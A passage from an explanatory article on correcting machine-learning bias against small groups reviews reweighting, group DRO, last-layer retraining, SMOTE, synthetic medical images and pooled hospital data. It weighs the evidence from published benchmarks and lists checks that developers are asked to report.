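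Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one over land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the task was to recognise blond hair, and blond men were rare. In MultiNLI, the task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the worst-served group.

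| Training | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until the model fits the data | Ordinary | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| | Group DRO | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| With a strong L2 penalty | Ordinary | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| | Group DRO | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Stopped early | Ordinary | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| | Group DRO | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

When the models fit their training data perfectly, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but hardly at all on the other two datasets. With regularisation or early stopping, it helped a great deal. Regularisation without group DRO made the two image models much worse for the rarest groups, because a model that cannot fit every example makes more of its errors on the groups that contribute least to the average loss.

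Models also overfit small groups more easily, so Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's measured error, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant that developers tune. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

Ordinary weighting did nearly as well as group DRO on the images but failed on MultiNLI. Its accuracy there for the worst-served group was 64.8%, below the 66.4% of a tuned model without weights, apparently because it overemphasised the rarest group at the others' expense. For simple models such as logistic regression, some set of fixed weights always gives the same solution as group DRO, but Sagawa and colleagues show that this need not be true of neural networks.

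Group DRO has the same weakness as worst-group sampling, because a group with many random mistakes in its labels keeps most of the weight.

### Retraining only the last layer

*Deep feature reweighting* needs less computation and starts with a network trained in the ordinary way. Developers freeze every layer except the last, then train a new last layer on held-out data with equal numbers from each group. This works when the network has learned both useful and misleading features but relies too much on the misleading ones. If the network never learned to represent how a disease looks in a particular group, a new last layer can't add that information.

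Last-layer retraining needs group labels only for the held-out data, while group DRO needs them for the whole training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the two stages of training. Retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out data were better balanced than the original training data. Some researchers had reported gains even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data, but those gains came mostly from procedures that balanced the held-out data indirectly, such as giving more weight to examples that the original network got wrong.

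Exact balance isn't always best. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell slightly as the held-out groups approached equal size. Pan and colleagues suggest choosing the mix for this second stage using the direction of improvement they calculate, rather than making the groups equal.

### How the methods compare

In 2021, Idrissi and colleagues compared several methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, a collection of online comments that models classify as toxic or not. They tried 50 settings for each method and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on separate validation data. Averaged over the four datasets, worst-group accuracy was 73.5% for ordinary training, 78.4% for oversampling small groups, 78.8% for undersampling large ones and 80.5% for group DRO. Nearly all of group DRO's lead came from MultiNLI, and undersampling was seven times faster.

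More importantly, ordinary training reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 63.7% and 47.8% for the best ordinary models of Sagawa and colleagues. Much of the specialised methods' advantage in the earlier tests may therefore have come from weak baselines. Group labels mattered most for choosing between models. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead of using group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

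Newer results are less favourable to reweighting. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared 13 bias mitigation methods against carefully tuned ordinary training on seven image datasets. The table shows results for the worse-served group, as AUC × 100 for the two skin datasets and accuracy in percent for the others.

| Dataset and groups | Ordinary | Resampling | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
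|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 skin lesions, by age | 84.7 | 84.8 | 84.0 | 82.5 |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin images, by skin type | 88.4 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 88.6 |
| CelebA, by sex | 83.8 | 83.4 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| FairFace, by sex | 66.3 | 64.5 | 65.2 | 62.5 |
| Waterbirds, by background | 84.2 | 84.9 | 84.5 | 89.1 |

Last-layer retraining gained 5 points on Waterbirds but did little or nothing for people in the other four datasets, and sometimes made things worse. Group DRO improved results for both groups in only one of the seven datasets and worsened them for both in five. Tan and colleagues conclude that datasets like Waterbirds make these methods look better than they are, because a misleading background is easier to correct for than the subtler differences between groups of people. RandAugment, which randomly alters training images, for example by rotating them or changing their colours, helped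 most consistently. It improved results for both groups in all seven datasets, although it wasn't designed for fairness.

These groups are broad, and few are scarce. For instance, women are 24% of the people in one of the datasets, and older patients are 29% of those in HAM10000. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about a group that makes up 1% of the data, where weighting has the most to correct.

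Researchers have also tried reweighting in models that reconstruct medical images from scanner data before another model makes a diagnosis. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) reports modest gains in fairness. Reweighted sampling reduced image quality and diagnostic performance less than directly penalising unequal error rates did, but it also reduced bias slightly less.

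Most benchmarks draw a group's training and test examples from similar sources, so they don't test the assumption that the people sampled resemble those missed. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changes the make-up of the minority group between training and testing, for example by altering which species of bird it contains. Most existing methods then had notably lower worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. On CelebA, a method that had done slightly better than the paper's own on the original data dropped by about 34.7%.

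### Weights or a better mix

In their experiments with different allocations, Rolf and colleagues also trained models with importance weights and, for the two image datasets, with group DRO. Both methods helped most when one group was almost absent from the training data, and helped less as the allocation approached the best one. Neither ever helped as much as a well-chosen allocation.

The type of model mattered too. Group DRO reduced the groups' errors on the images more than importance weighting did. Weighting had little effect on the models that predicted course certificates and income, and it made the predictions of book ratings worse.

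For the city, even modest recruitment would achieve far more than weights alone. Recruiting 900 more members of the small group would raise the effective sample size at equal shares from 396 to about 3,630.

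## Can synthetic or borrowed data fill the gap?

Developers who cannot recruit more members of a small group can create synthetic records or borrow data. Under EU law, they should establish that synthetic data would not suffice before they use sensitive personal data to correct a bias. Substitutes can come from interpolation between real records, generative models, models pretrained on other people's data, or datasets from other institutions. They help only if they add true information that the group's own sample lacks or let a model make better use of that sample.

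### Interpolating between real people

The best-known way to make up records is the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique (SMOTE), which dates from 2002. It picks a real example $x_i$, finds its five nearest neighbours of the same kind, chooses one of them, $x_j$, at random, and places a new example on the line between the two:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose one patient is 60 with a blood pressure of 140, and a neighbour is 70 with a blood pressure of 160. If $\lambda$ is 0.3, the synthetic patient is 63 with a blood pressure of 146. SMOTE was designed for rare outcomes, such as a disease, but developers can apply it to a demographic group in the same way.

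SMOTE creates each synthetic patient by interpolating between two real ones, so it can't produce anyone more unusual than the people already in the data. It also makes a group look more uniform than it is. If the two patients in each pair were chosen independently, the new values would have two thirds of the real variance, because $(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2$ averages 2/3 when the interpolation weight $\lambda$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. SMOTE pairs neighbours, which resemble each other, so the actual loss of variance is usually smaller.

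*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) tested SMOTE on 106 datasets with six kinds of model. SMOTE improved a measure that combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of other people it correctly clears in 83.5% of the 636 combinations, but it improved AUC in only 49.7%. This means SMOTE mostly makes a model predict the rare outcome more often, rather than making it better at telling who has it. Developers can also make a model predict the outcome more often by lowering its decision threshold. With two strong kinds of model, a tuned threshold beat SMOTE even on the combined measure.

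SMOTE also distorts predicted risks. If 5% of patients are ill and developers add synthetic ones until half the training set is ill, they multiply the odds of illness in the training set by 19. A patient with a true risk of 5% then gets a prediction of about 50%, and one with a true risk of 1% gets about 16%. SMOTE made predicted probabilities less accurate in 470 of the 636 combinations.

There is little evidence on whether oversampling narrows gaps between demographic groups. In their survey, Intharah and colleagues found five medical studies that compared these gaps with and without oversampling. Four reported smaller gaps with oversampling and one had mixed results, and Intharah and colleagues leave the question open.

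### What a generator cannot know

A generative model learns the patterns in real records or images and produces new ones that follow them. In *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) point out that a model trained only on the dataset developers want to enlarge "cannot add new information" about the target population.

The city's 1% group has five sick members among its 100 training records. Suppose the disease causes a rash on the palms in a tenth of the group's sick members and in nobody else. The chance that none of the five has the rash is $0.9^5$, or 59%. If none does, a generator trained on these records can produce 10,000 records of sick members of the group, and none will include the rash. The training set will look balanced, but a model trained on it won't learn to connect the rash with the disease.

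Information theory makes the point precisely. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown facts about the group, $S$ for the real sample and $\tilde{S}$ for synthetic records made from $S$ alone. If $I$ measures how much data reveal about $\theta$, then

$$I(\theta;\, S, \tilde{S}) = I(\theta;\, S)$$

The generator's random noise adds variety, but that noise has nothing to do with the group.

Synthetic records can still help a model that makes poor use of the real ones, for example by discouraging it from memorising them. But Kulynych and colleagues cite two studies in which generators trained on the same data did about as well as, or modestly better than, copying records or using SMOTE. Larger gains need outside information, which can come from another dataset, pretraining or assumptions that developers build in.

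Those assumptions can be wrong. *CAMEO* (2026) rejects generative models for images of lesions on dark skin because the data to train them do not exist, so their output would be "extrapolation rather than observation". Its own method keeps every pixel of a real lesion and replaces the skin around it with any of six skin types. This assumes a lesion looks the same on all skin, which is false for some diseases. Psoriasis tends to look salmon pink on light skin but greyish or violet on dark skin.

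*CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) relies instead on the assumption that the effects of attributes such as age and sex roughly add up. Its generator learns these attributes separately and combines them, which can produce images of intersectional groups it has never seen but will miss anything specific to the combination.

### Diffusion models and real patients

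Most recent image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a label such as a diagnosis. In an influential early test, *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023) used diffusion models to balance training sets for three kinds of medical image.

The skin-image experiment used 16,530 labelled cases from the United States. Its hardest version limited the training data to at most 100 images from the scarcer sex, then added generated images with equal numbers of each sex. Compared with ordinary training, this raised the classifier's sensitivity to four high-risk conditions by 27.3% on real American patients it hadn't seen and by 63.5% on real patients from Australia, where the gap between the sexes also shrank by a factor of 7.5.

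These are large gains, but the generator had more training data than the classifier, including unlabelled images from the Australian population and from a third population in Colombia. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using unlabelled images from the place where doctors will use a model, but it doesn't show that a generator can make up for having no images of a population.

The chest X-ray test is cleaner in this respect, because the generator used no images from the outside hospital. On 17,723 real images from that hospital, average AUC rose by 5.2% and the gap between the sexes fell by 44.6%. However, neither sex is rare in X-ray collections.

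### FairGen and a case of harm

In a newer method, *FairGen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator, and trained it further on medical images, showing it scarce combinations of group and disease more often. Physicians also compared pairs of images and chose the one that better matched a described disease, and the generator learned from their choices. The researchers then trained classifiers on real and generated images together, giving more weight to whichever group the classifier performed worst on.

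The table compares classifiers trained on real images alone with classifiers trained on real images plus synthetic ones from either an ordinary Stable Diffusion model or FairGen. Skin images are grouped by skin tone (light, medium or dark), brain scans by age (under or over 75), and X-rays by sex. Lower numbers are better.

| Images and measure | Real only | With Stable Diffusion | With FairGen |
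|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, departure from demographic parity | 18.22 | 25.04 | 4.51 |
| Skin, departure from equal opportunity | 7.56 | 8.19 | 2.70 |
| Brain, departure from demographic parity | 2.68 | 2.87 | 1.66 |
| Brain, departure from equal opportunity | 1.68 | 1.87 | 0.66 |
| X-ray, departure from demographic parity | 1.61 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| X-ray, departure from equal opportunity | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

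Training with ordinary synthetic images made the skin and brain classifiers less fair than training without them. A separate score, which is higher when a classifier serves its groups better, fell from 5.11 to 3.76 for skin and from 48.24 to 34.18 for brain scans. The same kind of generator helped on X-rays.

FairGen did much better, but the extra weight on the worst-served group, rather than the synthetic images, could account for part of the gain. The evidence for dark skin also comes from few real people. Only about 230 of the 2,150 skin images (10.6%) show dark skin, and if the researchers set aside a fifth of those for testing, they would have about 46 images across five diseases. In tests on outside collections, FairGen did well on some fairness measures but not all.

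An expert also compared 20 pairs of real and generated images of each type, and thought the generated image matched the disease better in 85% of the skin pairs, 55% of the X-ray pairs and 25% of the brain pairs. Ktena and colleagues suspect that their synthetic images helped because they were unusually typical examples. A generated image that looks more like the disease than a real one is not entirely reassuring, because the patients a model most often misses may be those whose disease looks atypical.

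### Small tests behind large claims

Other encouraging results for dark skin are based on even fewer real patients. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh, 2026) describes a study in which paediatric dermatologists approved or rejected each synthetic image. Training on the approved images helped patients with dark skin most, but there were only seven such patients.

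*Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (2026) tested classifiers on two outside collections of real images. Adding real training images to synthetic ones raised accuracy on dark skin from 72.7% to 100% in one collection and lowered it from 82.5% to 77.5% in the other. Those percentages match 8 and then 11 correct answers out of 11, and 33 and then 31 out of 40, so neither change is strong evidence that adding real images helps or hurts.

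In *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026), a generator trained on 1,407 images of dark skin produced 808 synthetic ones. But the data used to check the classifier included some of these synthetic images, so the classifier's results don't confirm any benefit to real patients. A separate model that outlines lesions did have a test that used only real images.

### Borrowing what a pretrained model knows

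Developers usually fine-tune a large model that was pretrained on a large collection of other data, rather than train one from scratch. A pretrained model already recognises edges, textures and perhaps ribs, so it needs fewer local examples. In the scaling law from Rolf and colleagues, pretraining mainly reduces the part of a group's error that data from anyone can reduce. The part that only the group's own records can reduce may remain, unless the pretraining data included people like them.

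Some models are pretrained without real people's records. TabPFN, for example, was trained on millions of simulated tables. Intharah and colleagues tested a recent version on 38 tasks and found that it ranked cases better than two strong conventional methods. Its performance fell when they added SMOTE, which creates synthetic examples of the rarer outcome. The tests compared outcomes rather than demographic groups, so they don't show whether TabPFN can replace data from a particular group.

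The source of the pretraining data matters too. When Ktena and colleagues replaced their usual pretraining collection with a different one, the skin classifier mostly became less accurate and less fair.

Synthetic images can also serve as pretraining data. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) describes chest X-ray models trained first on synthetic images and then on real ones. In one test collection, these models had a higher average AUC than models trained only on real images in all eight groups defined by sex and race. In another, average AUC was higher in seven of the eight groups, with no significant change for Asian women.

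Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, compared this order with mixing the two kinds of image. They generated 40,000 chest CT slices, with equal numbers for every combination of sex, age band and COVID-19 status. For each of ten sex-and-age groups, they measured the correlation between predicted and true diagnoses, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for guesswork.

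Training on all 58,499 real slices gave a score of 0.17 for the worst-served group. Pretraining on the synthetic slices and fine-tuning on 585 real ones gave 0.52. By contrast, training on the synthetic slices mixed with 500 real ones scored lower on average than training on the full real set, and the mixture needed about 20,000 real slices to score higher. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the synthetic slices did harm when real ones were few, but they did not test this by training a model on the 500 real slices alone.

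The success is also doubtful. The method used far more real data than the 585 slices, because the researchers had already trained the generator on another 62,829. Those slices also appear to overlap with the ones used to test the classifiers. And the generated images may not have been balanced by age at all. When a separate program sorted them into five age bands, its choice matched the requested band only about a third of the time.

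### How a second hospital can do harm

Real records from elsewhere avoid the problems of synthetic ones, but adding them can still make a model worse. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used four large chest X-ray collections and nine diagnostic labels to compare models trained on data from one hospital source with models trained on data from two. They tested each model on patients from both sources, divided into four groups (the sick and the healthy at each source), and recorded its accuracy on the group it served worst. Adding the second source lowered this accuracy in 47 of 108 cases (43%), even though the added images came from one of the two sources being tested.

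They suggest that the models learn a shortcut, using an image's source to help predict the diagnosis. Pneumonia, for example, appears in 6.8% of the images in one collection and 1.3% in another, so the source becomes a useful clue when developers pool the two. Networks can easily learn to identify the source. One could distinguish the collections in each of two pairs with 99.6% accuracy from a patch of eight by eight pixels. A model that relies on the source will tend to miss sick patients where the disease is rare and raise false alarms where it is common. In 37 of the 47 failures, accuracy rose for patients whom the shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the others.

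Part of the fall may have a simpler cause. Adding data from a hospital where a disease is rarer lowers the disease rate in the combined data, so a model may predict the disease less often at every hospital, whether or not it has learned a shortcut.

The groups in this experiment were hospitals and diagnoses, not demographic groups, but the same mechanism is especially dangerous for a tail population. Suppose the city has 100 records of its 1% group, five of them from ill members, and adds 900 from a specialist clinic, where 540 of the patients are ill. A model that detects the clinic's camera and labels everyone photographed with it ill, and everyone else healthy, will be correct for 635 of the 1,000 people but will miss all five ill members in the city's own records.

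Compton and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut by discarding images, mostly of people without the disease, from the source with the lower disease rate until the two rates matched. This balancing improved on plain pooling in 45 of the 47 cases where plain pooling had failed, but it beat training on a single source in only 33 of them. In the 61 cases where plain pooling had helped, balancing made results worse in 26, probably because it discarded data.

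### Diluting the right patients with the wrong ones

Even without a shortcut, outside data can pull a model away from the patients it should serve. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, describe the problem as a trade-off between the amount of data and its similarity to the target population. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ measure how far two sources differ from that population. If $n_1$ of the $n$ training records come from the first source, the mixture's distance is, for many common measures, at most

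$$\frac{n_1}{n}\,\delta_1 + \left(1 - \frac{n_1}{n}\right)\delta_2$$

Suppose a hospital has 1,500 records of its own, with a distance of zero, and adds 4,500 from another hospital with a distance of 0.4. The limit rises from zero to 0.3. The extra records reduce variance, but the model may also learn relationships from them that don't hold locally.

Shen and colleagues tested borrowed data by predicting deaths in 12 American intensive care units, with 1,500 training records and 400 test records from each. Data from one hospital raised AUC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third. To choose sources in advance, they trained a simple program to tell two hospitals' records apart. The more easily the program distinguished them, the worse a model trained at one hospital tended to perform at the other, though the correlation was only −0.30.

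At one hospital, training on local data alone gave an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC to 0.855 but lowered accuracy for the worst-served group from 75% to 50%. Adding data from the three least similar hospitals lowered the AUC to 0.826. At another hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 58% to 83%. Shen and colleagues think small samples probably explain the fall at the first hospital, so the experiment can't show how outside data affect the worst-served patients.

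Differences in patients' age, sex and race did not significantly predict which hospitals' data would transfer well. A hospital that treats many patients from one group may therefore not be a good source of records for patients from that group elsewhere.

### What to demand before relying on substitutes

The most important check is to test the model on real members of the group from the place where people will use it, with records that were not used to build the generator or the classifier. Kulynych and colleagues see synthetic data as most promising when developers have records for a few hundred such people, enough to test a model but not to train one. With fewer, developers can miss even a large benefit or harm. If the city kept all 100 of its records for testing, it could measure a 30% error rate only to within about 9 percentage points, and it would have no local records left for training.

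Synthetic patients cannot replace this test. Ibrahim and colleagues propose using them to find the worst-served groups, and their synthetic test set ranked the groups in the same order as a large real one on two measures. But the generator had trained on many of the patients in that real set. A synthetic test set also lacks whatever the generator failed to learn, so nobody in it would have the rash on the palms.

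Users should also ask for several other things:

- Developers should report results for the same real data without the substitutes, and with simple remedies such as reweighting or a tuned threshold.
- They should set aside the test set before they create any synthetic records. Intharah and colleagues read 110 applications of SMOTE or similar methods, and 46 had resampled the data first. A synthetic patient made from a test patient can then end up in the training set and inflate the test score.
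- They should check the generated data separately for each group, as *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) recommends. In *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2025), images of melanoma did not get steadily darker when the researchers requested darker skin types. *MedEqualizer* (2025) compares three generators of hospital records, and each distorted the shares of demographic groups in a different way.
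- A high realism score is not enough. Kumarasinghe and colleagues used the most common one to choose synthetic training images. It gave the best classifier for one type of skin lesion and did no better than random choice for another.
- For pooled data, they should report the disease rate at each source, and test whether a program can tell the sources apart.
- They should treat synthetic records as potentially identifying. Because SMOTE places new records on straight lines between real ones, Ganev and colleagues could reconstruct an average of 85% of the real minority records from a fully synthetic dataset. Image generators can memorise patients too: Dar and colleagues detected copies of about 37% of patients' scans.
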